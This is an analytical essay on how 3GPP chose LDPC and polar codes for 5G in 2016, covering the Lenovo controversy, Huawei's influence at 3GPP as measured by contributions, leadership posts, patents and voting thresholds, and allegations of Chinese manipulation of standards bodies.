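In Reno, RAN1 dropped the idea of dividing data by block size. It assigned LDPC to all mobile broadband data and polar codes to the control channel, in both directions. An unnamed attendee, commenting on the industry blog 3G4G (2016), said that both choices came out of an evening session, in one "way forward agreement". Three companies had presented polar decoders there, two of them with results from dedicated chips. The comment is weak evidence of how the session went because it is anonymous, but the result it reports matches the standard.

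According to ABI Research, the finished specification uses LDPC to protect user data and paging messages, which the network sends to reach an idle phone. Polar codes protect control messages and the broadcast channel, which a phone has to read before it can connect. The shortest uplink control messages use a simple block code instead. Every 5G phone therefore needs both LDPC and polar decoders, although the LDPC decoder handles far more bits.

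Huawei led the successful polar proposal, R1-1613211, but lost the data channel, which was the larger prize. The blogger 阿米尔C lists ZTE, China Mobile, China Telecom, Coolpad, Hytera, Spreadtrum, Nubia, OPPO and Xiaomi among the proposal's Chinese supporters, and recalls that Chinese media first reported that polar codes had "crushed" their competitors, then complained of misreadings. The blogger also pointed out that Huawei's technical case relied on results from many companies, including Nokia, Intel and MediaTek.

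### Was there a vote?

Later press reports describe these decisions as votes. TechNode, a news site covering Chinese technology, reported a "first round of voting" in Lisbon in which only Huawei voted for polar codes alone, while Lenovo voted for LDPC and most Chinese manufacturers voted for LDPC with polar. It also reported that polar codes won a second vote in Reno.

None of the press accounts gives a count of votes for and against each proposal, which a formal ballot would have produced. TechNode's description of Lisbon closely matches the meeting notes, which list companies under the options they preferred. Such a list has no more formal force than a show of hands. TechNode also describes companies dividing among four options at once, whereas a formal 3GPP vote would have put each option to a separate yes-or-no decision.

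Accounts from people who followed the meetings also suggest a negotiated agreement. Signals Research Group's *The Politics of 5G Standardization: An Eleventh Hour Kumbaya, or Rock-Paper-Scissors* (2016), written by analysts who attended the Reno meeting, says 3GPP came to "an agreement of sorts". Huang mentioned the 71% threshold but stressed consensus and called the result a compromise. These accounts don't rule out a formal ballot at some point in the two meetings, but they do mean that "Lenovo voted against Huawei" is probably a loose way of saying that Lenovo's name was on a list.

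### The Lenovo affair

The lists attracted little public attention for eighteen months, until a post about them went viral on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, on 9 May 2018. Media stories accused Lenovo of selling out "the country's core interest" by siding with Qualcomm, according to Sixth Tone's *China’s Tech Luminaries Back Lenovo Amid Public Backlash* (2018). The United States had just banned its companies from selling chips and components to ZTE, and many Chinese people were asking how far their industry depended on American technology.

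Liu Chuanzhi, Lenovo's retired founder, answered on 16 May in a public letter with two of the group's current leaders. According to Sixth Tone, they attributed Lenovo's choices to "technical capabilities and domestic industry development". In TechNode's translation, Liu said of the Reno meeting that Lenovo had considered "the country's overall industrial cooperation, innovation, and development" and then firmly backed polar codes, even though it had done little earlier work on them.

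Liu had also spoken to Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, who had no complaint about Lenovo's conduct and thanked it for its support. Liu wrote that the two agreed Chinese companies should stay united and not let outsiders provoke them. Huawei also thanked Lenovo publicly. Nearly 100 Chinese companies and their founders sided with Lenovo, including Jack Ma of Alibaba, who objected to "pinning political labels that incite public anger".

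The letter is the most direct evidence that national loyalty influenced a company's position in 2016, since Liu says that Lenovo chose a code it had hardly worked on and gives the national interest as a reason. But he wrote it during a campaign that attacked Lenovo as unpatriotic, so he had strong reason to exaggerate the company's patriotism. Huang, also speaking for Lenovo in the dispute, described the debates as primarily technical and said they concerned company interests rather than national ones. That account suited Lenovo too, because it made the earlier support for LDPC look harmless.

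Lenovo's supposed change of sides was also smaller than its critics and defenders assumed. It supported LDPC for data in Lisbon and polar codes for control in Reno. These positions were compatible, and MediaTek and InterDigital had held both in August. LDPC was eventually chosen for the data channel. Huang was partly wrong to say, in Lenovo's defence, that many other Chinese companies had supported LDPC at both Gothenburg and Lisbon. This was true of Gothenburg, but in Lisbon Lenovo was the only large company headquartered in mainland China to sign for LDPC alone.

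The backlash came too late to affect anyone's choice in 2016. It may have mattered more afterwards, because Chinese delegates had seen that a technical preference could be treated as a public test of loyalty years later. Zhan Jiang, a journalism professor in Beijing, warned in Sixth Tone of a "spiral of silence", in which people keep quiet for fear of being called traitors.

### How far technical merit explains the result

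The result mostly matches the engineering evidence, as it should if merit alone decided the contest. LDPC was the safer choice for long blocks and very high speeds, while polar codes with list decoding did best on short blocks, which are typical of control messages.

RAN1's choice of LDPC for small data blocks is harder to explain, because polar codes had a good case there too and the Lisbon agreement had left that range open. One technical reason is that several companies doubted whether the proposed way of sending extra check bits for a failed block worked well with polar codes, while LDPC's supporters had shown that their code could do it. Control messages do not use this kind of retransmission, so polar codes could be used there without this problem. Using one code for all data also meant that designers did not need to add a second data decoder.

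The alternative to polar codes on the control channel was 4G's tail-biting convolutional code. Its encoder slides a seven-bit window along the message and computes three check bits at each step, each from a different selection of bits in the window. An ordinary convolutional encoder starts with an empty window and adds six zeros at the end to clear it, which is a large addition to a 20-bit message. A tail-biting encoder avoids this by loading the last six message bits into the window before it starts, which joins the end of the message to the beginning in a ring. The decoder then looks for the most likely sequence of window contents around the ring.

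The convolutional code takes little computation and engineers knew it well, but each message bit affects only seven consecutive steps, so the protection doesn't get stronger as the message gets longer. A polar code spreads each bit's influence over the whole block. This difference fits what both camps claimed in August. The convolutional code's supporters claimed an advantage on the shortest messages, and Huawei argued that polar codes performed better as messages grew.

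By October, Huawei could cite other companies' results. In its Lisbon paper, it reported that polar codes with a list size of 32 made fewer block errors than the convolutional code on messages of up to 200 bits, citing simulations by ZTE, CATT, Intel and a Chinese state institute as well as its own. For a list size of 4, which is much cheaper to build, it cited two contributions from Nokia. Intel supported LDPC, and Nokia had co-signed the proposal for the convolutional code two months earlier, so neither had an obvious motive to overstate the performance of polar codes. But Huawei chose which results to include, and the convolutional code's supporters had pointed out that list decoding could improve their code as well.

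RAN1 could have kept the older code for the control channel without harming 5G much. 4G had used it there for years, and the South Korean operator KT combined it with LDPC in its own 5G specification. Polar codes probably corrected errors in control messages better, but the margin was so small that a reasonable engineer could have preferred the cheaper, more familiar option. Technical merit explains why nobody seriously considered using polar codes alone for long data blocks, but it is less convincing as the whole explanation for why RAN1 chose them for the control channel.

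### How far nationality explains it

The best evidence for a national bloc is how Chinese organisations changed position between August and October. ZTE, Xiaomi, OPPO, vivo, Potevio and Xinwei had all signed for LDPC in Gothenburg, but in Lisbon all six signed both proposals that included polar codes. CATT moved from turbo to polar. No simulation result in those seven weeks led Samsung, Qualcomm, Nokia or Intel to make the same move, so it is hard to believe that all seven Chinese organisations moved purely because of new technical evidence.

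They did not have to abandon LDPC, because the proposal they signed alongside Huawei still used it for large blocks. The case for LDPC in August had rested mainly on large blocks and high speeds. MediaTek and InterDigital moved in the same direction, and MediaTek even submitted a paper on reducing the memory that polar decoders needed. Of the 28 names on Huawei's own proposal, 17 were mainland Chinese and five were Taiwanese. The others included Deutsche Telekom, the Canadian operators Bell and Telus, and Etisalat of the United Arab Emirates.

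The number of Chinese names also overstates how many Chinese companies decided independently. HiSilicon and the British firm Neul, both on the list, belonged to Huawei. ZTE appears alongside its chip subsidiary and Nubia, a phone maker that had grown out of ZTE. China Mobile, the largest state-owned operator, supported polar codes in August and again in November but signed neither polar proposal in Lisbon, which would be strange if the government had organised a bloc.

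The Chinese companies also had commercial reasons to act together. China's three big operators buy network equipment from ZTE and Huawei and sell phones from Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo. Two of the operators sided with Huawei in Lisbon, and a supplier has good reason not to oppose its largest customers over a code it finds acceptable. Phone makers that already paid royalties to Qualcomm might also have welcomed a standard in which other companies held more of the patents. But because the state owns the operators, their wishes as customers can't be cleanly separated from industrial policy. IMT-2020 also gave Chinese companies a forum for coordinating their positions before a 3GPP meeting, although that alone doesn't show that they did so.

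Two facts count against strict bloc voting, in which companies follow their nationality regardless of their own technical or commercial views. No other Chinese company backed Huawei's preferred outcome, as the Lisbon notes list Huawei alone in favour of polar codes as the only data code. Where other Chinese companies did join Huawei, they asked for something that firms in several other countries also wanted.

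Their support still mattered a great deal. Without the mainland names, the proposal for LDPC with polar would have had 16 signatories in Lisbon instead of 33, five of which had also signed for LDPC alone. RAN1 could then have treated Huawei's camp as a small minority and adopted LDPC for everything except perhaps the control channel. Mainland support probably kept polar codes in contention, but Huawei needed the LDPC camp's agreement on which channel would use them.

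### A bargain between the camps

The way the questions changed between Lisbon and Reno suggests that the two camps made a trade. After Lisbon, RAN1 had to decide separately on small data blocks and the control channel, and according to the comment on 3G4G, it settled both in the same evening session. Huawei's side gave up its claim to small data blocks, and RAN1 chose polar codes for the control channel, where Nokia had supported a different code in August. Neither camp could reach 71% on its own, and the first 5G release had a tight schedule, so both had good reason to compromise.

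Companies also negotiated outside the meetings. According to Huang, Huawei and Lenovo discussed their differences after Lisbon, and Lenovo then supported polar codes in Reno. China Policy adds that Wang Yanhui, head of a Chinese phone industry alliance, attended the meetings and confirmed Huang's account to the Chinese magazine Caixin. Private talks like these are common in standards work and would explain the shift in positions at least as well as an instruction from Beijing.

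The bargain did not give every camp a share, however. RAN1 adopted neither of the codes proposed by the camp around Ericsson, LG, Orange and NEC, which wanted turbo for data and the convolutional code for control. This camp was by far the smallest in Lisbon, and some of its members had already prepared to lose. The LDPC-only proposal carried a note that Ericsson could accept it, and 3GPP's document list for the meeting includes a proposal by Ericsson, Intel and Qualcomm on the basics of LDPC design. The bargain seems to have satisfied those who could block a decision, as would be expected under a 71% threshold.

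The evidence for the bargain is circumstantial. No participant has described an explicit trade of one channel for the other, and delegates could simply have found LDPC better for data and polar codes better for control messages. The technical evidence also limited what the companies could trade. No company proposed giving polar codes the data channel and LDPC the control messages, which would have been just as even a split but would have used each code where it was weakest.

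### Who owns the codes

Patent ownership matters if companies were bargaining over royalties, but neither code belongs to one company or country. Gallager invented LDPC codes so long ago that no patent can cover the basic idea, although companies can still patent the specific LDPC design that 5G uses and efficient ways to encode and decode it. Polar codes come from a Turkish university, and Tal and Vardy, at the University of California, San Diego, developed the list decoding that made them competitive.

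Samsung led the LDPC-only proposal in Lisbon but later licensed polar coding technology from UC San Diego. After RAN1 chose polar codes for control, even their opponents had to use them, and part of the licensing income went to an American university. Huawei is a large patent holder in the field, with about 23% of the granted patents in ABI Research's search, but other owners hold most of them. This undermines the idea that choosing polar codes meant handing the control channel to China.

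It is less clear how the royalties from each code divide among companies. Both codes are in the same specification, TS 38.212, so a patent declared essential to that document might concern either code or neither. Owners also usually license portfolios of thousands of patents rather than individual techniques, so a phone maker negotiating with Huawei or Qualcomm doesn't receive a separate bill for error correction. Outsiders therefore can't easily estimate how much the choice of code strengthened each company's position in those negotiations.

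### The 6G test

3GPP's study of 6G gave companies a chance to reopen the decision. By then the United States had put Huawei on the Entity List, which bars organisations from receiving American technology without a licence, and Western governments had become much more suspicious of Chinese influence over standards. If companies had accepted polar codes in 2016 only under political pressure, they could have used the 6G study to try to remove them.

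3GPP kept both codes as the starting point for its 6G study. The study's terms call for channel coding that uses "LDPC and Polar Code as baseline", with extensions where 6G needs them and the added complexity is acceptable. Apple moderated the discussion of control channel coding in Bengaluru in August 2025, according to 3GPP's *FL summary #2 for AI 11.4.1 on Control Channel Coding* (2025), where "AI" stands for agenda item. Two months later in Prague, Apple and ZTE shared the moderator's role, according to 3GPP's *FL summary#1 for 6G channel coding* (2025). So an American company helped run a process that started from polar code, the code associated with Huawei.

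Since then, the discussion has been about how to extend the codes. In February 2026, RAN1 was considering several maximum block sizes for LDPC, according to 3GPP's *FL summary#1 for 6G channel coding* (2026), which ZTE moderated. In June, 3GPP confirmed this direction by deciding to reuse most of the 5G coding.

Several years of commercial use have evidently not exposed a serious flaw in polar codes, which counts against the claim that politics forced a bad technology on the industry. It is much weaker evidence that polar codes were the best choice for control channels in 2016. A 6G phone will almost certainly have to work on 5G networks too, so its chip will need decoders for both codes anyway, and companies with patents on either code have a reason to keep it in 6G. The study's terms also made 5G's waveforms the benchmark for new ones and included efficient spectrum sharing between 5G and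 6G as a goal, so the preference for existing technology went well beyond coding.

By 2016, two generations of mobile networks had used turbo codes, and AccelerComm and its partners argued in Lisbon that phones would need a turbo decoder anyway to work with 4G. RAN1 still dropped turbo codes because they struggled with 5G's speeds. Companies will therefore replace an established code when it can't meet a new requirement, but so far no 6G requirement rules out polar codes for control messages.

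## How much influence does Huawei have at 3GPP?

Huawei has an unusually large presence at 3GPP and a lot of power to set the agenda, which it shares with a few competitors. But neither Huawei nor Chinese companies as a whole have the votes to control decisions. In 2016 Huawei needed the agreement of rival companies to get polar codes into 5G. Since then it has submitted more documents to 3GPP than any other company, and Western politicians have taken such figures as a warning. ITIF's *Mapping the International 5G Standards Landscape and How It Impacts U.S. Strategy* (2021), a report by a Washington think tank, quotes US senator Mark Warner's fear that "China is setting the standards for the future", which is a broader claim than the usual measures support.

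### Contributions submitted

Ericsson still led in total contributions to 3GPP in 2021. *How to count and valuate SEP declarations and contribution data for 5G* (Pohlmann, 2021) gives totals across all generations since 1998 of 149,760 for Ericsson, 143,531 for Huawei and 123,240 for Nokia. Qualcomm was fourth with 65,753. Pohlmann ran IPlytics, a company that sells data on patents and standards and is the source of many of the figures in this debate.

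Huawei submits more 5G contributions to 3GPP than any other company. IPlytics data from 2019, which ITIF reports, credit it with 19,473, 29% more than Ericsson's 15,072. ABI Research's *Top Three 5G 3GPP Contributors* covers 2016 to June 2024 and gives Huawei 95,411, Ericsson 78,046 and Nokia 54,892, which puts Huawei 22% ahead of Ericsson. IPlytics and ABI Research count differently, so the lead may not have shrunk, but these figures don't show Huawei pulling away. LexisNexis' *Who Is Leading the 5G Patent Race?* (2026), which uses the IPlytics database, reports a record of over 90,000 technical contributions on 5G in 2024 and again puts Huawei first.

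A count of contributions gives every document the same weight. The proposal that put polar codes on the control channel counts as one contribution, and so does a request to correct a typing error in a specification. Pohlmann distinguishes documents that start a new specification from those that change an existing one, and new features from corrections and editorial edits. He argues that any measure of technical leadership must exclude non-technical contributions. LexisNexis excludes them, but its count still gives a complete design the same weight as a small technical adjustment.

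Joint proposals also complicate the counts. Huawei's polar proposal in Lisbon had 28 signatories, so it counts as 28 contributions if every signatory gets credit, but as one if only the lead company does. According to Pohlmann, the first company listed usually supplies most of the technology, while the others may contribute little beyond their support. Companies can also have reasons to submit more documents than the work requires. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service owned by LexisNexis, reports that China subsidizes its companies' participation in standards work and pays them for technical contributions.

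### Contributions approved

Counting only approved documents removes some of the padding. In the 2019 data, 3GPP had approved 30% of Huawei's 5G contributions, 34% of Ericsson's, and 33% each of Qualcomm's and Nokia's. That makes about 5,840 approved documents for Huawei (19,473 × 0.30) and 5,120 for Ericsson (15,072 × 0.34), so Huawei's lead over Ericsson drops from 29% to 14%.

Later data reverse the order. IEEE ComSoc's *ABI Research* (2023) gives figures for the working groups most relevant to handsets, and ABI Research's count to June 2024 covers 3GPP more broadly:

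| Count | Huawei: submitted | Huawei: approved | Ericsson: submitted | Ericsson: approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5G, 2019 data | 19,473 | about 5,840 (30%) | 15,072 | about 5,120 (34%) |
| Handset-related groups, 2023 data | 43,753 | 15,266 (35%) | 36,375 | 11,601 (32%) |
| 2016 to June 2024 | 95,411 | about 37,200 (39%) | 78,046 | about 28,900 (37%) |

Huawei may have become better at getting its documents approved, or ABI Research may define approval differently from IPlytics. Strategy Analytics' *Infrastructure Giants Lead 5G Standardization*, which covers the first 5G release and part of the second, found that Nokia had the highest approval ratio. All of these counts show small differences between the big equipment makers, and none suggests that 3GPP treats Huawei's proposals very differently from its rivals'.

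Approval rates are also hard to interpret. A company with many contributions and a low rate may be out of step with the rest of the group, as ITIF suggests, but it may also have revised its proposals often, because every revised version counts as a new contribution. A company that succeeds with its fourth version has an approval rate of 25% for that proposal, even though it got most of what it wanted. A company that submits only routine corrections could have a high rate and hardly any effect on the technology.

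ITIF also cites a 2021 figure of 22.9% as Huawei's approval rate, but it is almost certainly Huawei's share of all approved 5G contributions. ITIF gives Nokia 14.3% on the same measure, and Nokia's approval rate is unlikely to have fallen from 33% to 14.3% in two years. Diario Digital's *Huawei lidera el ranking y le siguen LG Electronics y Samsung Electronics* (2021) reports similar numbers from IPlytics' November 2021 ranking and explicitly presents them as shares of the total: 21.64% for Huawei, 17.52% for Ericsson and 12.89% for Nokia.

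This reading would also explain why ITIF compares the number with Huawei's 31% share of the telecommunications equipment market. ITIF concludes that Huawei's weight in 3GPP is no greater than its commercial success would suggest. The comparison slightly favors Huawei, because chip makers, phone makers and operators also write contributions but sell little or no network equipment. An equipment maker's share of contributions will therefore tend to be lower than its share of the equipment market, although Ericsson's was higher.

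### Leadership posts

Huawei's most prominent post was the chair of SA, the services and architecture group, which Georg Mayer held from March 2019 to April 2023, according to 3GPP's record of the group's officials. Mayer changed employer in August 2022 but finished the term, still formally representing Huawei. The three previous chairs came from Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung, and Puneet Jain of Intel has held the post since Mayer. Huawei also supplied a vice-chair from 2013 to 2017.

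Chinese companies as a group have done well in SA for longer. ITIF counted leadership posts in SA and its working groups from 2011 to 2021, assigning subsidiaries to their parent company's home region. Chinese companies held 11 chairs and 26 vice-chairs, and North American companies held 5 chairs and 50 vice-chairs.

In 2025, 3GPP's groups filled 17 of their 18 chairs and 30 of their 38 vice-chairs. The 3GPP newsletter of November 2025 lists all 56 officials with their companies. Sorted by the home of the parent company, they divide as follows:

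| Parent company's home | Chairs | Vice-chairs | Total | Companies with most posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 6 | 14 | 20 | Huawei 4, China Mobile 3, China Telecom 3 |
| Europe | 4 | 11 | 15 | Ericsson 4, Nokia 3, Deutsche Telekom 3 |
| United States | 5 | 5 | 10 | Qualcomm 4, Apple 2, InterDigital 2 |
| South Korea | 3 | 4 | 7 | Samsung 6, LG 1 |
| Japan | 0 | 4 | 4 | NTT Docomo 3, KDDI 1 |

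The Chinese total includes Motorola Mobility, which belongs to Lenovo, and the European total includes T-Mobile US, which belongs to Deutsche Telekom. Shortly after the newsletter published its list, 3GPP recorded that KDDI's post had gone to Nokia.

Huawei has 7% of the posts, the same as Ericsson and Qualcomm and fewer than Samsung. Chinese companies together have 36%, more than companies from any other country. China's three state-owned operators hold eight posts, twice as many as Huawei, so focusing on Huawei leaves out much of the Chinese presence.

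Some posts also matter more than others. Huawei chairs CT, the group for the core network and terminals, and SA5, which deals with network management. It holds no leadership post in RAN, the radio group, which Samsung chairs. South Korea's science ministry says that RAN's work covers 70–80% of the patents related to 3GPP, and that a chair at this level helps set the direction when members disagree (*Korea Produces First Chairperson for 3GPP Technical Plenary*, The Asia Business Daily). The ministry was celebrating a Korean success, so it had reason to stress the post's importance.

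RAN1's members re-elected a vice-chair from Huawei in October 2023, according to 3GPP. Huawei no longer has a vice-chair there, but the group's new chair comes from China Mobile, a state-owned operator. If Beijing wanted to influence 6G radio technology through a chair, one from China Mobile would be at least as useful to it as one from Huawei. The chair would still have to follow 3GPP's rules on impartiality and appeals. Chinese members also can't fill such a post by themselves, because a candidate in a contested election needs 71% of the vote to win on the first ballot. If nobody reaches that, the leading candidates go to a second ballot.

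### Attendance

Huawei stands out most in attendance. *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* compared participation in 3GPP, the IEEE's Wi-Fi group and the Internet Engineering Task Force. The share of Chinese participants had grown in all three, although Western participants were still a clear majority. In the most recent years of the data, Huawei sent more people to each group than any other organisation did, which no company had done before.

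A larger delegation doesn't get more votes at 3GPP, but it can read more of its rivals' proposals, attend parallel sessions and negotiate informally. In 2025, 3GPP held 176 meetings with 27,000 registrations, and a company with few delegates can't follow everything. ITIF cites an estimate that each engineer sent to standards meetings costs a company around $300,000 a year, so a team of 50 would cost about $15 million a year.

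*Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* also compared attendance with leadership. In all three bodies, Chinese individuals made up a much smaller share of working group chairs than of participants. But Huawei, like other large companies, had more chairs than expected from its attendance alone. Both findings can be true because Chinese participants are concentrated in a few companies, above all Huawei, while European and North American participants are spread across many.

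The gap for Chinese individuals may partly be due to inexperience. Previous experience in standards work was the best predictor of who became a chair, and many Chinese participants had started recently. After the 2025 elections, Chinese-owned companies held a third of 3GPP's chairs, which suggests that the gap may have narrowed. But that share is based on the chairs' employers, and Huawei's officials need not be Chinese. Chinese engineers also work for Western companies.

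The chapter predicted that Huawei's leadership role would grow, because the company had hired far more people with standards experience than its competitors and attended meetings more regularly. That growth is not obvious at 3GPP so far. Huawei has lost the SA chair and its post in RAN1, and it holds only four of 56 posts although it has the largest delegation.

### Declared 5G patents

Huawei has declared more 5G patents than any other company. Analysts usually count patent families, which group the filings for one invention in different countries. Diario Digital reported that Huawei held 15.93% of active 5G patents in November 2021, followed by LG with 10.79%. LexisNexis counted over 66,000 granted and active 5G families in October 2025, up from 53,000 a year earlier, and Huawei still had the most. In the previous year's edition, reposted as LexisNexis' *2026 Global 5G Patent Ranking* (2026),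 companies based in China held over 40% of declared 5G families, while American, Korean and European companies held 15–20% each.

Huawei's lead depends on what one counts:

| Measure | Huawei's rank | First place |
|---|---|---|
| Declared families worldwide, May 2021 | 1st | Huawei |
| Declared families filed in the US, Europe and Japan, May 2021 | 4th | Qualcomm |
| Granted and active families, October 2025 | 1st | Huawei |
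| The same families, weighted for citations and countries covered | 2nd | Qualcomm |
| Families declared for Release 15, the first 5G release | 1st | Huawei |
| Families declared for Release 18, the first of "5G-Advanced" | 6th | LG |

eeNews Europe's *US study shows 5G patent competition* summarises the US patent office study that produced the 2021 rankings. Filing in three major markets costs more than filing in one, so companies tend to do it for inventions they expect to be valuable. Some of Huawei's patent families may not have reached all three markets by 2021. The rankings by release, from IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei, Qualcomm, Samsung, and Ericsson Leading Patent Race*, could mean that Huawei's position is weakening in newer technology, but they include only granted patents, and many applications for Release 18 may still be pending.

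Most of these patents may not be essential. PA Consulting's *5G Standard Essential Patents Transparency* (2025) finds that the share that proves essential has not passed 50% in any generation. Pohlmann cites expert reports from court cases that estimate this share at 10–47% for 2G to 4G.

Adjusting for whether patents are essential changes the results considerably. *Who is leading 5G development* (2020), by the law firm Bird & Bird, used audits of each company's 4G patents to estimate how many of its 5G patents were essential. It put the European Union first with 31.4% of 5G patents, South Korea second with 23.7% and China third with 19.3%. This method would understate China's share if Chinese companies had become better at developing essential technology between the two generations, which is quite possible.

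Huawei's patents also bring in much less money than their number suggests. In 2024 it earned about $630 million from patent licences, compared with $5.6 billion at Qualcomm's licensing business, according to IEEE ComSoc. Over the years, Huawei has paid nearly three times as much in royalties as it has collected. This is partly because it charges less. ITIF reports that Qualcomm could charge up to $16.25 per phone, while Huawei announced a rate of $2.50. Patent income is therefore weak evidence of who shaped the standard, but it contradicts the idea that Huawei's patent lead forces Western companies to pay it heavily.

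### The votes needed to block or impose a decision

A formal vote would be the most direct way to control 3GPP's decisions. A proposal needs 71% of the votes cast to pass, so a bloc can block one with more than 29% but needs 71% to pass one if everyone else opposes it.

Nobody publishes a running figure for China's share of the votes, but membership gives a rough idea. In 2021, ITIF counted 710 members, of which 128 had joined through China's standards body, CCSA, and another 10 were Chinese members of Europe's ETSI. These 138 made up 19.4% of the total. If every member voted and all 138 voted the same way, they would still need a lot of help:

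| Aim | Votes needed out of 710 | Chinese members | Votes needed from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a proposal | 206 | 138 | 68 |
| Impose a proposal | 505 | 138 | 367 |

To impose a decision, the bloc would have to win over 64% of the other members. CCSA's share of the membership rose from 18% in 2021 to 21% in September 2023, but this barely changes the result. Even the members that joined through ETSI, which include many American and Asian subsidiaries and made up 55% of the total in 2023, would fall well short of the 71% needed if they all voted together.

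Blocking is more realistic than these totals suggest, because some members will abstain or will not have attended enough meetings to vote. If all 138 Chinese members voted but no more than 337 of the other 572 (59%) did, the Chinese side would have over 29% of the vote. Turnout that low is easy to imagine in a specialised group. For the Chinese members to impose a decision, turnout among the others would have to be below 10%.

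The 19.4% estimate could be too high or too low. It counts Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies that belong to CCSA, but leaves out Chinese-owned members that joined through bodies other than CCSA and ETSI. Many members, Chinese and non-Chinese, rarely attend. Since Huawei attends more regularly than anyone else, the Chinese share of votes in an important working group could well be higher than the Chinese share of members. The calculation also assumes that all Chinese companies vote together, which they did not do in 2016, even when they shared a preference for polar codes.

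Huawei alone is far from either threshold. The cap on corporate groups limits it to 16 votes, enough to block a proposal only if members cast 55 or fewer in total. If they cast 200, Huawei would have 8%.

### Setting the agenda

Huawei exerts most of its influence well before a vote. Strategy Analytics found that 13 leading companies had submitted over 78% of 5G papers and led 77% of 5G work and study items, when 3GPP had more than 600 members. It ranked Huawei first overall, followed by Ericsson, Nokia, Qualcomm and China Mobile. A company that leads a work item organises the discussion and usually edits the draft, so it helps decide which problems the group takes up and which solutions it considers first.

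Huawei has enough engineers to start work items and keep them going. It can also hold up a consensus decision with far less than 29% of the votes. Ericsson, Nokia, Qualcomm and Samsung can hold up Huawei's proposals in the same way. If one of them resists, Huawei has to persuade it, offer it something or find enough allies to isolate it.

To establish how different 5G would have been without Huawei, one has to compare what the company asked for with what ended up in the specification, decision by decision. None of the counts can do this. On the 5G codes, Huawei got much less than it asked for. It has become a larger participant since, so a similar comparison for the main design choices in 6G would test its current influence better than another ranking of contributions.

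## Did Chinese participants manipulate standards bodies?

Huawei let other Chinese companies know in 2016 that it expected their support at 3GPP, according to one of its researchers. An anonymous source has made a more serious allegation about a 3GPP election the following year. Beyond these two episodes, there is little public evidence of Chinese participants breaking a standards body's rules. There is much stronger evidence that Chinese authorities pay companies to take part in standards work, which has helped fill one UN body with proposals of doubtful value. These accusations differ in how serious and how well supported they are, though Western critics often treat them as a single campaign.

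### The alarm in Washington

In March 2019, US senators Mark Warner and Marco Rubio asked the Director of National Intelligence for a public report on China's role in 5G standards (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Rubio Ask Intelligence Community for Public Report Detailing Chinese Participation*, 2019). They wrote that their committee had heard "anecdotal concerns" about Chinese political pressure in bodies that had "historically functioned as technological meritocracies". They feared that the Chinese state was coordinating its big telecoms companies, and that the resulting standards would favour Chinese patent holders or "introduce deficiencies into 5G networks". The senators asked for specific examples and said American companies lacked the information they needed to push back. Their letter was mainly a request for evidence, although others later treated the problem as established.

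The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further in its 2020 annual report, which includes a section, *The China Model* (2020), on China's "use of technical standards to achieve its geopolitical goals". The commission argued that Beijing uses standards to "advance an alternative technological order", as quoted in BloombergQuint's *U.S. Urged to Do More Against Rising Threat of Assertive China*. *How the West could win a technological ‘shadow war’ with China* (2020), a Los Angeles Times opinion piece, placed this "shadow war" inside the ITU.

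Bate, an analyst quoted by Defense One (2021), worried about companies voting "for the sake of patriotism" rather than for the best technology. She gave the example of China pushing for a standard "that enables greater surveillance".

### China Standards 2035

Many of the critics pointed to China Standards 2035, a project that China's standards administration and the Chinese Academy of Engineering launched in 2018. Dai Hong, a Chinese standards official, said at the time that global standards were still taking shape and that this gave Chinese industry "the opportunity to surpass the world". A writer for Asia Times called the project a sequel to Made in China 2025, the government's industrial plan, and argued that it aimed to control the rules for emerging technologies.

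According to Sheehan and Feldgoise, the project was a research exercise, and the government never fully adopted its recommendations, which caused "intense infighting" in the Chinese bureaucracy. In *Transatlantic tech de-risking from China*, testimony to the US-China commission, Rühlig (2023) describes one idea the government left out, a standards forum for countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The forum would have written regional standards and could have become a rival to the existing bodies.

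In October 2021, the Communist Party and the government instead issued a National Standardization Outline. It gives international standards as much weight as domestic ones, promises them more resources, and sets a target of 85% for their adoption in China. A government that wanted to abandon the international system would be unlikely to set that target, but China could also move toward it by turning its own standards into international ones. Rühlig cites an estimate that China's adoption rate fell from 69% in 1998 to 21% in 2017, far below the target, though other estimates differ.

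The Outline shows that Beijing wants more influence and considers standards a matter of national strategy. But the accusation of manipulation is about how Chinese delegates behave in meetings, and the Outline isn't evidence of that.

### Instructions to support Huawei

The most specific allegations about 3GPP come from a February 2021 *Wall Street Journal* article, which Electronics India reposted as *From lightbulbs to 5G, China battles West for control*. It describes two incidents, the first at the 2016 meeting in Reno where RAN1 chose polar codes for the control channel. Tong Wen, a Huawei researcher who worked on the proposal, told the newspaper that Huawei officials had indicated to executives of other Chinese companies that Huawei expected their support. "And, of course, they heard," he said.

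Tong had no obvious reason to invent this, since it fed the suspicion that Huawei had organised a bloc. But he describes a company seeking support from other companies, some of which were its customers or suppliers, and doesn't mention a government order. Companies at 3GPP routinely lobby each other. This case differs in the suggestion that Chinese firms could not easily refuse. Most of them had already signed proposals for polar codes in Lisbon a month earlier, so pressure in Reno alone can't explain why they changed position, though it could have helped to keep their support.

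The second incident took place about a year later, when candidates from Huawei and Qualcomm competed to lead an important 3GPP working group. Before the vote, the chairman warned Chinese representatives not to take their phones into the voting booths, because of a suspicion that they had to photograph their ballots or otherwise prove they had voted for Huawei's candidate. A person familiar with the vote told the *Wall Street Journal* that Chinese delegates from other companies had confirmed the suspicion. A Huawei spokesman said the company had acted "in a fully transparent and collaborative way".

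If the account is true, this was much worse than lobbying. The secret ballot lets members ignore such pressure, and a photograph would defeat that purpose. However, the source is anonymous and was repeating what others had said. The account also leaves open whether Huawei, a ministry or someone else wanted the proof.

Later writers have overstated the article's claims. Sheehan and Feldgoise, who are generally sceptical of the alarm, summarise it as reporting that Chinese participants at two meetings "were told that they had to vote for Huawei's proposal". In the first incident, Chinese participants were expected to support Huawei's proposal, and the *Journal* describes the outcome as a compromise. The second incident concerned the election of a chair, not a technical proposal.

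Rühlig quotes a Chinese academic who recalls that in Reno "almost all Chinese companies coordinated tacitly" to support polar codes, and who attributes this to nationalism. This supports the idea that the companies acted as a bloc, but they could have coordinated tacitly without being instructed to, and they also had commercial reasons to side with Huawei. Rühlig thinks the state uses forums such as the IMT-2020 group to make coordination easier but doesn't set the companies' priorities, and that outsiders often overestimate China's unity.

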